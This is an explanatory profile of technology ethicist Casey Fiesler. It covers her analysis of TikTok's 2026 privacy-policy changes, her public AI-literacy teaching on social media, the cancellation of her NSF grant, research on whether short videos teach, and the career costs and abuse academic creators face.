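In January 2026 Fiesler found herself telling an angry public that it was partly mistaken.

TikTok's US business had passed from its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to a joint venture with mostly American owners. On 22 January new terms of service and a new privacy policy took effect, and users had to accept them to keep scrolling. Screenshots of the policy spread quickly. Many people noticed that it listed sexual orientation and immigration status among the sensitive information TikTok may collect, and concluded that the new owners had started collecting this information.

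Fiesler, whose research has found that people neither read nor understand platform policies, examined TikTok's changes and wrote about them in *Fears about TikTok’s policy changes point to a deeper problem* (2026). The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, published the article on 6 February.

Fiesler used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to compare the new policy with the version from August 2024, a method anybody can copy. Both versions had the same list of sensitive information, and both referred to information "you disclose", for example in a video or a survey answer. So if a user talks about their immigration status on TikTok, TikTok then has that information, and it acknowledges this in the policy. Fiesler thinks the list is probably there because state privacy laws such as California's require companies to name the categories of data they collect.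 Meta's policy has a similar list.

She then looked for what had changed and found that the new policy allows TikTok to collect precise location data, depending on a user's settings. TikTok could already use people's internet connections to estimate their location. To get a GPS location, it would need the user's permission through the phone, which it hadn't yet requested from US users when she wrote. Other large apps and TikTok's European policies have similar terms. In Britain, people who want a feed of nearby events and businesses have to turn on precise location.

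The blog Pixel Envy came to a similar view of the immigration claim. Its post *Fears About TikTok U.S. Are Only as Grounded as Fears About Other Products Supported by Behavioural Ads* compared two versions of a magazine article that had repeated the claim. The magazine had since rewritten the article and admitted that it had misidentified the policy.

Comparing the policy texts shows only what TikTok has told users it may do, which isn't necessarily what it does. The same sentence can also matter more under a new owner. A user who didn't mind ByteDance holding a video about their immigration status might mind a company whose owners have ties to the US president holding it, and knowing that the wording dates from 2024 wouldn't reassure them. Wording that is standard across the industry doesn't make TikTok unusually bad, but users may still have reason to worry about it.

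Fiesler largely makes this allowance herself. She writes that it still matters who controls people's data and feeds, and that many users were uneasy about the new owners' ties to Donald Trump, particularly Oracle's. Technical failures in the first week then made people suspect censorship, but TikTok blamed a power failure at a data center. Uninstalls rose by 130 percent in the days after the change, but nobody can say how many people left because of the policy, since the sale, the policy and the failures all came at about the same time.

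Fiesler's larger argument is that if a huge share of a company's users assume the worst, "that’s not a reading comprehension problem; it’s a trust problem". She thinks companies should write policies that people can read, since many now require a college or even graduate reading level, but that rebuilding trust is probably more important.

She is probably right that clearer writing wouldn't have been enough, because a policy can only reassure people who believe the company will follow it. But confusion and distrust were more connected than her sentence suggests. People did misread the list, and they were quicker to believe the alarming reading because they already distrusted TikTok. The pop-up could have included a short note on what had changed since the last version. Users would have seen that the location terms were new and the sensitive-data list wasn't, and those who still objected to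 the owners could have focused on the ownership instead of the list.

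## Audiences, funding and the academic career

### Followers and views

Fiesler's TikTok following has grown slowly since early 2022. She had nearly 100,000 followers in March 2022, 16 months after her first video, and almost 120,000 in January 2026, so her average monthly gain fell from about 6,000 to a little over 400. Yet some of her videos have drawn millions of views, according to Times Higher Education.

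Following someone matters less on TikTok than on most platforms. The For You feed can show Fiesler's videos to people who don't follow her, and may show none to people who do. Follower counts are a poor guide to how many people see a video. *The Gender Gap in Science Communication on TikTok and YouTube* (Eizmendi-Iraola, Peña-Fernández and Morales-i-Gras, 2025) gives figures for ten popular science accounts on TikTok. One with 83,000 followers averaged about 303,000 views per video, while another with 1.2 million averaged 288,000, though two of the three largest accounts did have the highest averages.

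The millions of views aren't a good guide either, because they come from Fiesler's most popular videos, not her ordinary ones. Her slow growth could mean that fewer non-followers see her videos than in 2021, or that just as many see them but don't follow her.

Fiesler also valued TikTok because the gender balance of her audience there was so different from YouTube's. A study by Eizmendi-Iraola and colleagues supports such a difference less than its headline figures suggest. The researchers chose five women's and five men's accounts on each platform, and the women got 57 percent of the views on TikTok but only 3 percent on YouTube. The gender balance of commenters on the women's accounts differed much less. Women wrote about 42 percent of the comments on TikTok and 36 percent on YouTube, although the researchers guessed gender from usernames and could classify only about a third of the comments.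 Fiesler's own audience may have changed more because her subject also changed, from PhD applications to technology in general.

### People who aren't looking for a lesson

Fiesler thinks the people who seek out education aren't necessarily the ones who need it most. TikTok's algorithm shows her videos to some people who don't seek it out. She also posts on Facebook to reach people who don't use TikTok.

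Fiesler started her public Facebook page after someone told her who they most wanted to see her videos: "My dad. But he's only on Facebook." She was already posting on Instagram, and it was easy to share the same videos to Facebook. When people on Bluesky asked why she would post somewhere so toxic, she pointed to Facebook's older audience and to a commenter who hadn't known that AI makes things up. She acknowledged that the comment was "a single data point", but it came from the kind of viewer she had in mind.

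Someone who objects to Meta, Facebook's owner, might say that good videos help keep people on a bad platform. One professor's page does very little to keep them there, and the dad would be on Facebook anyway. The objection is stronger against everyone who posts there as a group, since each of them can make the same excuse. Fiesler replied that she understood the criticism but disagreed, and that she can discuss each platform's drawbacks with her students directly. Most of them aren't on Facebook, which they consider "for old people".

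Fiesler also teaches technology ethics in person. According to the news list on her website, in 2025 she talked about AI to middle and high school students at a summer camp in July, ran AI ethics sessions for the staff of Arapahoe Libraries in September, and gave the keynote at a library conference in Denver in November. Librarians are a good audience for her because they can pass on what they learn, for example by explaining how chatbots invent references to people who ask for a book that doesn't exist.

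In *AI Ethics for Everyone with Casey Fiesler* (2026), a talk for NCWIT, which promotes women in computing, Fiesler argued that AI literacy should mean knowing how AI systems work and what effects they have, rather than knowing how to use them. Far more people can learn enough to criticize an AI system than will ever build one. She also complained that people in computing treat ethics as a specialty or as someone else's job.

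Fiesler also performs stand-up comedy. Westword's *Robot Riot Brings Comedy and Science to RISE Comedy* lists her as the headliner of a show that opened in Denver on 6 February 2026, with a set about the ethical messiness of modern technology. In another act, a robot interrupted improvisers with rules suggested by the audience. Tom Williams, the robot ethicist who created the show, hoped people would notice that rules programmed into a robot also constrain the humans around it. Unlike people scrolling through a feed, a comedy audience has chosen to attend, though probably not to learn about ethics.

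### The cancelled grant

Late on Friday, 18 April 2025, Fiesler learned that the National Science Foundation had ended one of her three grants more than a year early. "This is the one that I thought was totally safe," she told The New York Times, which reported that the agency had cancelled more than 400 grants (Miller and Zimmer, 2025, *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*).

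Fiesler's grant was worth about $268,000, according to KUNC's *A CU professor got a grant to teach kids about artificial intelligence* (2025). It paid for a small team to make social media content to help young people understand AI. Press accounts describe the project differently. A photo caption on the KUNC page describes a program for schools about AI misinformation, while IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* describes a project to dispel misconceptions about AI and improve AI literacy.

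CU Boulder's *By the Numbers* (2025) more fully describes what is almost certainly the same grant, though it doesn't name Fiesler. College students would combine skills from computing, communications and media production to make better educational content about AI for young people who get most of their knowledge online. The students would also look for gaps in what those young people knew. Both the viewers and the students making the videos were therefore meant to learn from the project.

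The agency gave Fiesler no reason. She guessed that the problem was the word "misinformation" in the grant's abstract.

The National Science Foundation stated in *Updates on priorities* (2025) that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' free speech "in a manner that advances a preferred narrative". On a plain reading, this doesn't cover lessons on how AI works, because teaching teenagers that chatbots invent references doesn't remove anyone's posts or accounts. An official might answer that lessons about AI's effects take a side in a public debate, but Fiesler received no such argument about the content.

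It is unclear whether the word was the reason. In its guidance, the agency told applicants who wondered which words to avoid that "There is not a list of words," but that answer doesn't explain how staff had selected existing grants. Miller and Zimmer reported that in February the agency had reviewed grants containing words related to diversity, equity and inclusion, so it had searched by word before. Eric Wustrow, a Boulder engineer who had lost a grant for work against internet censorship in countries such as China and Iran, asked in the IBJ report, "Did they just Ctrl+f for certain words, ignoring context?"

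For *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research*, Indicator contacted the lead researchers on 136 grants that the policy might affect, heard back from 28, and confirmed at least 25 cancellations. One of the cancelled grants, probably Fiesler's, had "misinformation" in its abstract but was for educational material about AI. Her guess about the reason is the best explanation available, but it is unconfirmed. The cancellation was especially strange because the administration had made AI education a priority.

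Fiesler couldn't appeal. The agency reasoned that it hadn't accused these researchers of wrongdoing, so they had no accusation to dispute. By that reasoning, a researcher accused of breaking the terms of a grant would have had more opportunity to respond.

In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered the agency to restore grants to University of California researchers, but the order did not help a team in Colorado. In November, The Guardian (2025) reported that another judge had allowed the cuts to go ahead while the case against them continued. By then the agency had ended nearly 2,000 grants and 420 of them had been reinstated, according to the nonprofit tracker Grant Witness. The American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2026) was still fighting the terminations in July 2026, more than a year after it joined other organizations in a lawsuit.

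Income from TikTok couldn't have replaced the grant. According to Times Higher Education, the app pays larger accounts 30 to 40 pence per 1,000 views, so a video with a million views earns at most £400. To raise $268,000, or roughly £200,000, Fiesler would have needed about 500 million views. She says she has always made very little money from her videos and doesn't particularly care whether she makes any.

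Fiesler kept making videos without the funding, and she launched her AI ethics syllabus that August. But without funding, it is harder for one professor to find out what young people misunderstand about AI and which videos correct those misunderstandings.

### What people learn from short videos

To find out whether short videos teach people anything, researchers have to show the videos to one group, show something else to another, and compare the groups afterward.

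*Empowering Adults with AI Literacy* (Cao, Lee and Peng, 2025) reports an experiment with 94 adults aged 30 to 49, randomly assigned two to one to a training group or a control group. About 63 people watched short videos the researchers had developed on understanding, using and evaluating AI. The other 31 or so watched short videos about the history of AI.

The training raised people's confidence in using AI but did not significantly improve understanding or evaluation. It is unclear from the abstract whether people did no better on these or only felt no more confident about them, and it gives no effect sizes. Those who saw the training also became more afraid of AI bias, privacy violations and losing jobs to AI, although on average their fears stayed below the middle of the scale.

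This result isn't encouraging for anyone who makes such videos. Confidence without understanding could even do harm if it leads people to use chatbots more without getting better at spotting invented references.

But the experiment was small. With groups of 31 and 63, it had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.6 standard deviations or larger. At that size, the average person in the training group would score higher than about 73 percent of the control group. That is a large effect to expect from a few short videos, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in understanding.

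The control group also makes the result hard to apply to Fiesler. It watched short videos about the history of AI, and Fiesler makes videos of that kind herself, on ELIZA, the Turing test and the Dartmouth workshop. If history videos teach people something about how AI works, the control group learned it too, which made the difference between the groups smaller. The experiment compared two kinds of AI video and didn't test whether either is better than videos unrelated to AI.

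Real viewers may learn less than the study's participants, who had agreed to take part, because someone on the For You feed can leave after two seconds. They may also learn more, because a regular viewer can see dozens of Fiesler's videos over several years. The study's one clear gain was in confidence about using AI, which is not what Fiesler means by AI literacy.

Cao and colleagues interpret the added fear as a basis for critical thinking, because it moved people toward a moderate, better calibrated level. They may be right, but the middle of a survey scale isn't necessarily the correct amount of fear. To know whether people had become better calibrated, the researchers would need to compare their fears with the actual risks, or test whether the more fearful viewers judged particular AI systems more accurately.

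Better evidence may come from a Stanford project, led by the communication researcher Jeffrey Hancock, on which interventions best help people use AI with confidence and avoid deception. Fiesler has worked on a related problem in formal education. In a 2025 paper, she and her co-authors tested a questionnaire about critical reflection in computing and examined whether ethics courses make a difference. Giving viewers a similar questionnaire before and after they watch a set of her videos would be a reasonable start.

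### Does TikTok help a professor's career?

When Fiesler came up for tenure, several of her references praised her public scholarship (work for people outside universities), and specifically her TikTok account. In 2021, JP King of the University of Toronto had warned academics that "a million followers won't guarantee you tenure or a promotion", as Morbia reported.

Fiesler's references praised her TikTok account, but it may not have decided the case, because she had plenty of other work to show. She had been at Boulder for five years before she posted her first TikTok, and she won her CAREER award in 2021. A new assistant professor who spends the first two years on videos instead of papers is taking a much bigger risk. Still, the references are evidence that some senior academics count this work in a candidate's favor, and Fiesler hasn't had to play it down since. She now holds an endowed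 professorship, and the official biography on her website says she is particularly proud of her TikToks.

The work can be cheap in time. Oli Mould, a human geographer at Royal Holloway, University of London, told Times Higher Education that some of his videos take only about 20 minutes, and that they have led to media appearances. Alun Withey, a historian at the University of Exeter, reckoned that a post reaching 1,000 people reaches about 900 more than would read his journal article in a year. (Of course, 100 people reading an article get rather more of it than 1,000 people watching a minute of video.)

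Universities also benefit from this attention but have trouble attracting it themselves. Mould said that official university accounts can look corporate and that students see through them. Very few have more followers than individual academics like him, although the University of Oxford has almost 900,000. Universities therefore depend on individual academics, who receive the abuse that comes with the attention.

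### Insults and complaints

Commenters have insulted Fiesler's appearance and intellect, and accused her of being an AI hater. She finds the comments about her looks "pathetic and sad", and says that outside Facebook they are usually about her glasses. She would reconsider posting on Facebook if things got worse there. Some people have complained to her university instead of commenting.

For *The engagement paradox*, Lukan and Fecher interviewed ten social scientists who post on TikTok, five women and five men, in late 2023. Hateful comments were the most common problem, and women and minority creators said they received more of them than others did. Several interviewees feared that someone would publish their private information. Some had lost videos or accounts after waves of reports to TikTok that they believed were organized.

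Many had also learned to use the hostility. TikTok's algorithm counts angry comments as engagement, so they can help a video spread, and a creator can answer an insult with a new video. One interviewee's answer to people who made threats was that "it's just me getting all the views". Lukan and Fecher worry that this rewards academics for being antagonistic, which may help the individual but damage trust in science.

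All ten were still active on TikTok, and another 24 creators the researchers contacted didn't take part. The study missed anyone who had left the app because of abuse, so it probably makes hostility look easier to live with than it is. Complaints to an employer also don't fit the paradox, because they bring no extra views and go to people with power over the academic's career. The Toronto researchers had warned that even tenured professors might not be excused if colleagues thought their TikToks were inappropriate.

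One interviewee protected themselves by removing their name and all other identifying information. Fiesler would be much less useful if she did the same. She thinks social media is a good place to learn as long as people can judge the credibility of whoever is teaching them, so experts and educators should be there. TikTok gives viewers little help in judging credibility. *Bite-Sized Science* points out that the platform's verification feature confirms only that an account is authentic. Neil deGrasse Tyson's profile, for instance, identified him as a host and an author but didn't mention his doctorate in astrophysics.

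Viewers can look up Fiesler's name, university and research, whether they want to check her background or complain about her. But a professor can still be wrong, and an expert on technology ethics isn't automatically an expert on what AI will be able to do next year. Her list of sources lets viewers check her claims too.

### Learning together

Mould posts on TikTok himself, but he told Times Higher Education that academic education depends on classes and on "being together with peers", which TikTok could threaten if it goes too far. He connects this with a wider "atomisation" of education, in which people learn separately, like customers, instead of as a group.

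Fiesler argues that public teaching matters especially for new subjects like AI, which many people will never study formally. Most of her viewers, such as a dad on Facebook, wouldn't otherwise take a seminar at the University of Colorado Boulder, so her videos take nothing away from them.

Mould's worry is more serious for people who might otherwise have taken a class, and for universities looking to save money. An administrator who hears that two and a half hours of teaching fit into eight minutes of TikTok may wrongly conclude that videos can replace classes. Fiesler had found that the short version lost dialogue and nuance.

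Without her classes, Fiesler would also lose the chance to see students' work and discuss it with them. She wrote on Bluesky that she doesn't want to be "the AI police". She can't prove that someone used AI and considers false accusations unacceptable, so she grades the work itself. A student who hands in made-up citations will get a poor grade, and Fiesler will also talk with them about it. She wrote her students a guide to citation because she thought it was unfair to grade them on something nobody had taught them. A TikTok viewer can learn from her that chatbots invent references, but she won't know if that viewer later uses one in an essay.
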